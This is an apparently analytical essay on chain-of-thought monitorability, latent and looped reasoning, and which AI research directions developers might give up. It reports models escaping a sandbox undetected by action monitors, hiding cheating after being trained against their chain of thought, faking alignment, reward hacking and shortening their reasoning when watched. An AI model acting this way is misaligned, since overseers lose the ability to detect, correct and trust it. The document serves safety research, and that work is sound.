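At larger scale, looped models seem to be most efficient with two to four passes, although this rests on a handful of models. SMELT, published in September 2026, offers the fairest comparison because it matched looped and ordinary models on computing per token, total parameters and memory. A saving of 7 to 18% is worth having when a training run is very expensive, but a company could probably do without it.

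That figure may understate how much looping helps reasoning, since it measures how well a model predicts text in general. A 2025 study that Raschka describes tested memory and reasoning separately. Reusing layers barely changed how many facts a model could store, but it helped with multi-step maths problems.

The number of passes matters a great deal for safety. Looping everything twice doubles the depth between one token and the next, as doubling the number of layers would, and the model must still write a token after the second pass. Coconut, by contrast, can take one latent step after another for as long as its developer allows. Critics who object to "looping" in general would be grouping a modest change with a radical one.

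Raschka also describes a design that is harder to classify, the "full-bandwidth transformer" from August 2026, which writes every token but also passes its final internal state to the next step. In a one-billion-parameter model, this shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without making the answers worse, though the shortening disappeared after the model had learned to follow instructions. A company using this design could truthfully say that its model writes out a chain of thought, even if much of the reasoning had moved into the internal state.

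### Agents that exchange internal states

Companies increasingly run models in teams. The models normally send each other text, but they could send internal numbers instead. In 2023, Pham and colleagues had models debate this way. Each model sent a weighted average of the numerical codes for all the words it might have used, instead of choosing one word at a time, and this average carried information about the model's confidence. The method raised accuracy by 0.5 to 5% over debate in text.

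There is much less evidence for this design than for Coconut or looping. It could undermine monitoring even if every agent wrote out its own reasoning, because agents could agree on a plan in messages that nobody could read.

### The safety argument

Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025. Its authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Constantin (2026) pointed this out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* when OpenAI's model came under suspicion.

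The argument is that the worst things an AI might do, such as sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself onto outside computers, would probably take long planning to do unnoticed. Long planning needs working memory, and a transformer's only working memory of unlimited length is the text it writes. Because models learn language from human writing, they tend to use words in roughly the normal way. So a model planning something terrible would probably have to write down at least part of the plan in terms a monitor could understand.

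Latent reasoning weakens the middle step of this argument. A model with enough internal working memory could work through the whole plan without writing any of it down, even if it weren't being deceptive. The same design that saves tokens on a maths problem would also hide the plan.

A model may write out its reasoning because the task requires it or only because it tends to. Current models often explain themselves even on easy tasks, and monitors catch a good deal of misbehaviour this way. But this tendency gives weaker protection than a need to write would. Further training might remove it by accident, for instance by rewarding shorter answers, and a model that detects monitoring may stop writing out its reasoning. A model that can't complete a task without writing has to keep doing so, although it could still leave out the incriminating part.

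Without readable reasoning, researchers would also lose evidence about a model's goals and the reliability of its test results. Some models have revealed in their reasoning, before doing any harm, that they were only pretending to share their developers' goals. Written reasoning also sometimes shows that a model did well on a test because it had memorised the answers or realised that it was being tested, which nobody could tell from the answers alone. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people can't monitor also undermines legal accountability.

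The paper made mild requests. It asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a new architecture would make reasoning unreadable, developers should consider whether to go ahead, and explain the decision if they release it. The paper did not ask anyone to give up latent reasoning, and it warned that a firm promise to preserve chains of thought in their present form could hinder better safety methods.

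Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) takes a similar position on behalf of the industry. It calls this kind of monitoring "a fragile capability that could be easily lost" through development choices and recommends standard published tests. The industry therefore agreed in principle that written reasoning was worth protecting before anyone had to give up much to do so.

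### How much monitors depend on the text

If written reasoning disappeared, a monitor could still see the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and the answers it gives. If watching these is nearly as good as reading the reasoning, the case for not building models that reason without readable text is weak.

In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI compared monitors that read a model's chain of thought with monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Some tests changed the model's circumstances and measured whether the monitor could tell how the model's behaviour had changed in response. In others, the monitor had to work out which method the model had used, or whether its work had a particular property. The monitors that read the chain of thought did far better. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the conference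 version of the study, describes frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

The same research found that a developer can often choose between a large model that thinks briefly and a smaller one that thinks for longer and performs about as well. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, an extra cost the research called a "monitorability tax". Developers could therefore pay for some readability without changing the architecture.

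More recent work suggests that watching actions alone is becoming less reliable. In one experiment from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts in the least protected sandbox. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

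In that test, AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the model still refused to try in 64% of runs. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment can't show how much reading the reasoning would have helped, but it does show that a capable model often evaded the kind of monitor that would remain if the reasoning became unreadable.

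### Readability can decline without a new architecture

Korbak's argument depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers measure this no-CoT capability by giving a model maths problems and requiring an immediate answer. They rate each problem by how long a strong student would need to solve it. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another of Korbak's co-authors, estimated that Anthropic's best model could solve problems that would take such a student about three and a half minutes. That figure had been doubling roughly every nine months.

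A year later, AISI found a much larger jump. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student with strong competition results about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best model the institute had tested before. That is about 2.7 doublings, which would have taken two years at Greenblatt's rate. The two sets of problems may not be strictly comparable, and the times are how long students would take, not how long the models took. Astra reportedly uses loops as well, so we can't tell from its score how much of the improvement came from the architecture and how much from better training.

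OpenAI tried to separate these causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10, 2026. The researchers looked at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models. For each, they tracked two things relevant to monitorability: no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without a chain of thought, and controllability, meaning how well it can shape its chain of thought, for instance by following instructions about what to write there.

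Some changes to the architecture did improve reasoning without text, as critics of latent reasoning would expect. But so did ordinary progress in pretraining, which the study measured by perplexity. Perplexity describes how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without a chain of thought.

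Pretraining helps explain this, because people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may give the answer to a sum without the working, and a programmer may write a correct line of code without explaining it. To predict the next token in such a passage, the model has to do the missing work inside a single forward pass, so as it gets better at prediction, it tends to do more of this hidden work.

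draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence of the same relationship and calls on every frontier company to publish its own figures. A correlation across models can mislead, since the models that predict best also tend to be larger and deeper. Still, the OpenAI study points the same way, and it comes from a company that would presumably prefer a different answer.

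The finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve written reasoning by giving up one architecture, because perplexity is close to the main thing AI companies are trying to improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki describes the other methods used in modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and he proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress. Asking a company to stop lowering perplexity would be close to asking for a general pause.

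Evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought has also become less reassuring. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, found that frontier models were bad at this and that further training tended to make them worse. By November, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could make them better at it. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests measured what models can do when asked, they don't show how often models would do it unprompted.

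Models may also write less when they think someone is watching. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably shorter reasoning when researchers told them about a monitor, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote during a test that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises the possibility that models learn in pretraining that their reasoning is read, because their data may now contain many examples of laboratories doing so. That would be hard to undo because the examples include research warning about the problem.

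*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the AISI post, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute sees no sign that this will reverse by itself, but developers may be able to slow it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its answer. This training improved monitorability in three models whose chains of thought the researchers had deliberately made less informative.

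Even so, a fixed architecture still gives some protection. Better pretraining helps a model use its layers more efficiently but doesn't add layers, so a long enough task will still force the model to write out its reasoning. But fewer and fewer dangerous tasks may be long enough. Giving up Coconut-like designs keeps that limit in place while researchers look for something better, though nobody knows how much time this would give them.

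### The case for allowing latent reasoning

A chain of thought can mislead people as well as leave things out. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A reassuring chain of thought could be worse than none if it makes people less careful.

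These are good reasons not to treat a harmless-looking chain of thought as proof of safety, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, but they are weaker reasons for giving up readable chains of thought. A model can follow a pattern or take a hint without reasoning at length, so it can easily leave such things out. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding a harmful task when it was hard enough to require written reasoning. A chain of thought that omits small influences is still worth keeping if it reveals these harder harmful tasks.

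Raschka objects more narrowly that looping doesn't hide anything. A looped model still writes a chain of thought, and that text may get shorter only because the model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. He compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna. Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet hardly anyone worries that Sol is much harder to understand.

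He is probably right that two passes pose little threat by themselves, but comparing Sol with Luna does little to support his argument. In OpenAI's tests, a smaller model that thinks for longer can be easier to monitor, so perhaps people should worry a little more about Sol. It makes little difference to a monitor whether steps are missing because of loops or because the model got smarter.

Latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers, could even reflect the model's actual thinking more accurately than text does. People can read written reasoning, so companies have reasons to make it look respectable. Korbak and colleagues worry that if companies showed it to users, they would come under pressure to train it to "look safe". Training a model to give pleasing answers can also affect its written reasoning, because much the same machinery produces both. Nobody grades the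 internal numbers for their appearance, so training might distort the reasoning done there less, and someone with a tool for reading those numbers could get a truer picture than the text gives.

This argument works only if the tool exists and developers never train the model against it, since that training would teach the model to disguise its internal numbers too. A company disciplined enough to avoid that training could already protect written reasoning.

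Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers mean, has made some progress towards such a tool. In 2024, Yang and colleagues asked models questions with an unstated middle step, such as who the mother of a certain song's singer is, and could sometimes find the singer's identity in the internal numbers. Researchers can translate Coconut's latent steps into the words the model would have been most likely to write. Geiping and colleagues found recognisable patterns in their looped model's internal states, including a kind of orbiting motion when it worked with numbers. Some latent designs may also be easier to interpret. CODI, one of the methods tested in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, trains a model to align its internal states at certain steps with those of a model that reasons in text.

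Most of this work used small models on short problems where the researchers already knew the right intermediate answer. A monitor for a frontier model would have to find a plan that nobody expected, spread over thousands of latent steps. Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that reliable tools would need further breakthroughs. A May 2026 AISI report drew on 25 expert interviews. It treated internal activations as one of five sources of information for overseeing AI and described ways each could degrade.

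Better interpretability would also help with ordinary models, which do much of their work in internal numbers but also produce readable text. Progress in interpretability is therefore a reason to revisit a ban on latent reasoning later, when developers could test whether the tools were ready. They could train two models of similar ability, one with latent reasoning and one without, and give both the same opportunities to misbehave. They could then check whether tools that read the first model's internal numbers catch as much misbehavior as a monitor that reads the second model's text.

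## What other AI research directions have been proposed for abstention?

Researchers have proposed four main candidates besides latent reasoning. Developers could stop grading a model's chain of thought or what a probe detects in its activations, build tools instead of highly capable general agents, leave AI research to people, or keep dangerous biological data out of training. OpenAI and Anthropic both try not to grade reasoning, though both have done it by accident, and several developers filter biological data. Agents and automated AI research are worth far more commercially than the other two, and the frontier companies are pursuing both.

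### Grading a model's reasoning

Reinforcement learning usually grades a model's final work, such as an answer or a program. A developer can also grade the reasoning behind it, for example by rewarding valid steps or penalising plans to cheat. This can make a model more capable. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had one model write many solutions to each maths problem in a set and a second model pick the best one. When trained to judge every step, the second model picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% when trained only on final answers. Grading the steps could help most with tasks whose results are hard to check, and Korbak and colleagues think it might also teach models to reason in safer ways.

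The danger is that a model learns to write reasoning that scores well regardless of what it does. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in March 2025. A model they were training on programming tasks had learned to cheat, for instance by making a program quit before the tests could run. GPT-4o, an older model, caught 95% of the cheating when it read the chain of thought, but only 60% when it saw just the actions. The researchers then penalised the model whenever GPT-4o flagged its reasoning. At first it cheated less and solved more problems properly. With more training, it cheated often but no longer mentioned this in its reasoning, and GPT-4o missed most of the cheating.

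To see why in a simplified case, suppose a program that passes the tests earns 1 point, the developer subtracts a penalty λ when the monitor finds a plan to cheat, and an honest attempt passes with probability *p*.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | *p* |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 − λ |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 |

If λ is larger than 1 − *p*, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, which is consistent with the early improvement. But silent cheating earns the most on any problem the model can't always solve, so a model that discovers it during training will tend to keep doing it. Only better tests would remove the reward for cheating.

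Milder pressure can have a similar effect. Also in 2025, Skaf and colleagues penalised models for using particular strings of text in their reasoning. The models replaced those strings with others and kept solving the tasks the same way.

OpenAI had been trying to avoid this kind of pressure since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024. Pachocki recounts in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Since then, OpenAI has tried not to supervise the reasoning process. If only the outcome affects the reward, training doesn't directly reward a model for hiding bad intentions in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI described avoiding such supervision as an "ongoing commitment" for its frontier reasoning models.

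The rule has a drawback, though one a company can tolerate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the models' reasoning, which can therefore contain false claims and language that breaks the company's content rules. OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users.

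The larger drawback of not grading a model's reasoning is losing any safety benefit grading might have brought. Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably choose to grade if it made the model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. So far, that benefit is mostly hypothetical, whereas experiments have already shown that grading can make models harder to monitor.

### Breaking the rule by accident

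Anthropic says it avoids training against chains of thought or against monitors that read a model's internal numbers. But in April 2026, it disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

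Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples from Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With the older Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning.

Redwood thinks reading 100 random samples of what the graders saw would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples contained reasoning, the chance of drawing 100 samples with no reasoning is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to find.

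At the time, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of exposure, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made the same mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the attempts in the affected part of training. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's scores or on how well monitors could read the model.

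Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused, but still worried about a rare but important change. For example, if the model had mentioned wanting power in one in a thousand graded attempts, or only about 15 in every million attempts overall, training could have taught it to stop mentioning this, and a broad test of monitorability wouldn't show the difference. The reviewer gave roughly a 3% chance that the model had learned to hide something of this sort.

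Neither company seems to have harmed its models much, and both published what they found. But both companies broke a rule they had good reason to keep, and in Anthropic's case the same error went unnoticed through several models. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as AI systems take over more of the work of building training tasks.

### When grading the answer changes the reasoning

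A developer that follows this rule perfectly can still make a model's reasoning less informative by grading its answers. In November 2025, Drori and colleagues described two ways this happens. First, the same model writes the reasoning and the answers, so the effects of training on the answers can carry over to the reasoning. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to answers that score well, training will reinforce that reasoning too.

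One of the two remedies tested used separate models for the reasoning and the answer. The other applied the penalty for a bad answer only to the answer's tokens. Both gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the spillover while still grading answers. Giving up that grading would be close to giving up reinforcement learning.

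A badly designed reward can make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor even when nobody is trying to make the answers look safe. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. One task asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded going over it. Another asked the model to compare two responses that people had rated equally, but rewarded it for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude. The third asked for a correct program but rewarded it only if it passed some tests and failed others.

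The models learned to cheat because the reward favoured it, and did so in at least 93% of attempts on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the programming task. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating on average. Some answers were three times the word limit, even though the reasoning behind them was mainly about staying within it. Nobody had graded the reasoning or rewarded the models for hiding anything.

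Writing too much and favouring one company's model, like taking a hint, require no planning, so these results are weaker evidence about the long, difficult plots that worry Korbak and colleagues most. They do show that monitors can miss a bad habit that a model picked up in training. Flawed rewards, which can teach such habits, are common because nobody can check every task perfectly.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance. They gave a language model a range of scored attempts, asked it to guess what the reward favoured, and added the guess to the training prompts. The models being trained then began to write about the real target, with lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

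Pachocki also points out that, although OpenAI's rule still covers private reasoning, it is getting harder to say where private reasoning ends. When o1-preview came out, reasoning was mostly separate from the model's other output. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise much of that other output.

### Training against interpretability tools

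The same problem arises with tools that read a model's internal numbers. A probe is a small program that learns to detect something in those numbers, such as whether the model considers a claim false. Developers can use probes to test a finished model, or use their readings as a reward during training. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". If a model learns to satisfy the probe without changing its behaviour, the developer can no longer use the probe as an independent check.

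Some of the strongest evidence for the benefits comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. It used probes to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model makes up). One probe found factual claims in the text of a 12-billion-parameter model, and another estimated whether each claim was made up. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim, and further probes graded the result. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, and the probes were about 90 times cheaper to run than a large model with web search acting as an outside grader.

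Of the 58-percentage-point improvement, 35 points came from putting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which helped it avoid later errors, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 10 from training the model to be more truthful in the first place. A developer that gave up training against probes could still use them to flag suspect claims. When Goodfire did this with the original model and added its corrections to the text, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%.

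Goodfire runs its reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its score by changing its own activations. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company agrees that simpler methods teach a model to fool the probe. With the frozen copy, it found that a probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of training.

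*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) examined whether a probe remains accurate after researchers have trained a model against it. It tested training against several probes at once, keeping some probes out of training, and making new probes afterwards. Making new probes was enough to restore most of the accuracy. That is encouraging, but toxic language is easy to recognise from the output. A probe for deception matters most when the output looks fine, and it would then be hard to tell whether a new probe was right.

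Goodfire responds to the critics by proposing to train with interpretability tools that need little compute and keep different, more thorough ones for testing. It acknowledges that such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run. Many current tools rest on similar assumptions about how models store information, so training against one could weaken the others.

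Other interpretability researchers defend the work by arguing that every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that only experiments can show which signals are safe to use. This is a good argument for experiments on small models, but it doesn't require a frontier developer to train its main model this way, which is what Anthropic's rule forbids. Pachocki wants OpenAI to train monitors that can read a model's internal numbers, which is compatible with such a rule as long as the monitors' outputs aren't used to train the model.

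### Autonomous, general and highly intelligent systems

Aguirre's "tool AI" proposal rules out only systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples of what would remain. An auction bot acts by itself but can only bid. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not very well, and AlphaGo plays superb Go but nothing else. He would also allow systems with two of these properties, but with much more care. A system with all three could pursue goals across many fields, and people might be unable to stop it.

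Aguirre wants people to stay closely involved in what a tool does and to make the key decisions themselves. When a system acts alone, he wants its developer to give a numerical estimate of the probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Ideally, the developer would prove mathematically that the system has certain properties, for example that a person can always shut it down. When Aguirre wrote, such proofs were practical only for short programs and simple properties, but he hoped AI would make them practical for much larger programs.

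Aguirre thinks that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at tools, because biologists and doctors with powerful tools could make great progress without a data centre full of artificial geniuses. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But people could still build the more dangerous systems later, once they knew how to do it safely, while a catastrophe would be permanent. He also accepts that people could use tools to run scams or design weapons, and his answer to whether society can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe".

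The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more specific alternative. Bengio and colleagues described "Scientist AI" in February 2025, and in June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. It would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. In simplified form, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

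where the sum covers all the theories under consideration. If the likely theories disagree, the system reports that it is uncertain. It would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, which the writer may have done because it was true or for some other reason. Current models learn to imitate people and then to please them, and Bengio thinks that this is how they could pick up dangerous goals. Scientist AI would try only to explain and predict.

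A system that answers questions can easily become part of an agent, though. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal and then carries out the answer. A promise to build only non-agentic models would have to cover such programs too. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would do harm and block the action if that chance was too high. That might be its most practical use now, but it assumes that other developers keep building agents.

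Carlsmith expects this trade-off to be more severe than Aguirre hopes, and OpenAI's figures on its own research give some idea of it. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. But stepping in once or twice in six hours is very different from making every important decision. Requiring people to make all those decisions would use up much of the time that the agents save, and the loss would grow as agents needed less help.

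The market is moving from tools to agents. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". OpenAI has chosen to monitor its agents rather than give them up. For Astra itself, it monitors all tool use by outside customers for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power.

### Automating AI research

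In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now call this process recursive self-improvement. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research.

The gain is speed. In a report commissioned by Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had recently improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, which on a simple reading means AI supplied 0.8 of the extra year's progress. This estimate is very uncertain. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful because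 it might help competitors. He considers the idea of an intelligence explosion speculative and notes that the claims came out shortly before Anthropic went public.

OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Some teams had stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because agents now handled most of the researchers' problems. OpenAI also said that people still set its priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the work that researchers handed to agents.

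One argument for leaving this direction alone is that if models improve twice as fast, people have half as long to test each one before the next arrives. People would also understand each model less, because AI systems would have made more of the choices in building it. A misaligned model doing this research could pass on its goals to its successor or quietly weaken the tests. Even an aligned model might make a mistake, such as letting a grader see the chain of thought, and people might not notice.

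In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed as a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This would allow a good deal of automation, since people at OpenAI still approve the large steps. Some American lawmakers want to go further and ban self-improvement. Goodfire says it is not trying to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, but it is giving up less than a frontier company would, because its business is interpretability and scientific discovery.

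Pachocki shares much of the worry but decided differently. He wrote in September that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He stressed that he was not endorsing a great acceleration as the right choice for the research community as a whole. He thinks the current path leads to such an acceleration, and that people need to choose consciously whether to steer it, slow it down or do both, which is his preference.

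He also has safety reasons for continuing. Much of the practical progress on alignment came from capability work. For example, companies could monitor chains of thought only after they had built models that reasoned in text. Pachocki hopes an automated researcher will also work on alignment, and that strong, aligned models will help defend computer systems against dangerous ones. A company that kept AI out of research altogether would lose this help.

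The argument about the frontier is weaker than it looks, because a company could use it to justify pursuing any method that works, however dangerous. Pachocki gives nearly the same reason for OpenAI's decision around 2017 to seek far more computing power than it had planned. He says nothing else would have kept OpenAI at the frontier and let it influence how AI turned out. The argument also depends on what competitors do. In December, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026) reported his view that a company slowing down alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever doesn't. If he is right, that is a reason to seek an agreement, which he does call for, but it doesn't show that automating AI research is safe.

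OpenAI also has more choice than the word "only" suggests. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but doesn't prioritize this because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. If OpenAI can put off mathematics for this reason, it could in principle put off self-improvement research and work on mathematics instead.

An agreement would have to include a growing number of parties. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, reported in September that two start-ups had raised money to work on AI self-improvement, $650 million for Recursive Superintelligence and $50 million for Inherent. OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher in less than two years.

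Leaving AI research entirely to people would also mean undoing much of current practice. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. A more realistic form of abstention would leave people the decisions they still make, such as what to research and whether to train a larger model. Companies would give up little by doing this today because they hand over few of these decisions. They would give up more once AI systems made them better than people did, which is also when the promise would matter most.

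### Hazardous biological data

Keeping dangerous data out of training is meant to stop people from misusing a model, for instance to design a more dangerous virus. Unlike the other proposals, it does little to make the model easier to oversee. It is especially important for open-weight models, because a developer can't correct or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. It also makes the model less useful for science, since the same data could help researchers develop vaccines or track an outbreak.

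The best-known example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025. It works like a language model but predicts DNA instead of text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters from across the tree of life. They left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. As they intended, the model predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly, and it did little better than chance at predicting how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses.

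Excluding the data made misuse harder but didn't prevent it, because anyone with the missing data can put some of it back. Later in 2025, Black and colleagues further trained a version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting viruses it hadn't seen. It could also identify variants of the Covid virus that escape the immune system, although the added data contained no Covid sequences. But it did this poorly. Its score of 0.6 means that, given one variant that escapes and one that doesn't, it would rank the escaping one higher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

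Filtering has held up better with ordinary language models. For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents about dangerous biology, checked the doubtful cases with a small model, and removed the dangerous documents from the training data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects but scored close to chance on questions related to biological threats. They still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the dangerous text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

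Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month. Its filter lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its margin above chance. The model scored poorly even without the filter, so it is hard to say how the filter would affect a frontier model.

Filtering is less useful for models that can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt. An agent with a search engine can find such information itself, and a very capable model might work out some of what the developer removed. Developers therefore still need to monitor how people use these models.

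Some companies already filter biological data routinely. OpenAI, for example, reused filters from GPT-4o when it trained its gpt-oss models. But one group's decision to leave data out doesn't stop another from using it, which raises the harder question of who should have access to the data. In early 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into levels by how much it could help someone cause harm. Most data would remain open to everyone, and only approved researchers could train models on the small part that shows, for example, which mutations make a virus spread more easily.

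## How could developers choose which directions to give up, and how should the promise be worded?

Developers have most reason to give up a method when it makes models much harder to oversee and another method would make them nearly as capable. A promise also works better if people can define what it rules out and notice when someone breaks it. For now, designs that let a model reason at length in its internal numbers meet these conditions better than the other candidates. Researchers disagree more about the wording. Some want developers to promise a result, such as monitors that still catch sabotage, and others want them to rule out certain designs in advance. Promising both is probably the best option.

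### What a developer loses by giving up a method

Suppose a company could use one of two methods to improve its next model. Method A would add 10 units of capability, but monitors would catch only 60% of the model's attempts at misbehaviour, down from 90%. Method B would add 8 units and leave detection at 90%. If the company gave up method A, it would use method B instead, so it would lose only 2 units of capability, not 10. In return, monitors would miss 10 of every 100 attempts rather than 40.

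If method B added only 1 unit, the company would lose 9 units by giving up method A. Method A would reduce safety by the same amount as before, but the company would have to give up most of its progress to avoid that. This might still be the right decision, particularly if a single missed attempt could be disastrous, but competitors would be much less likely to follow.

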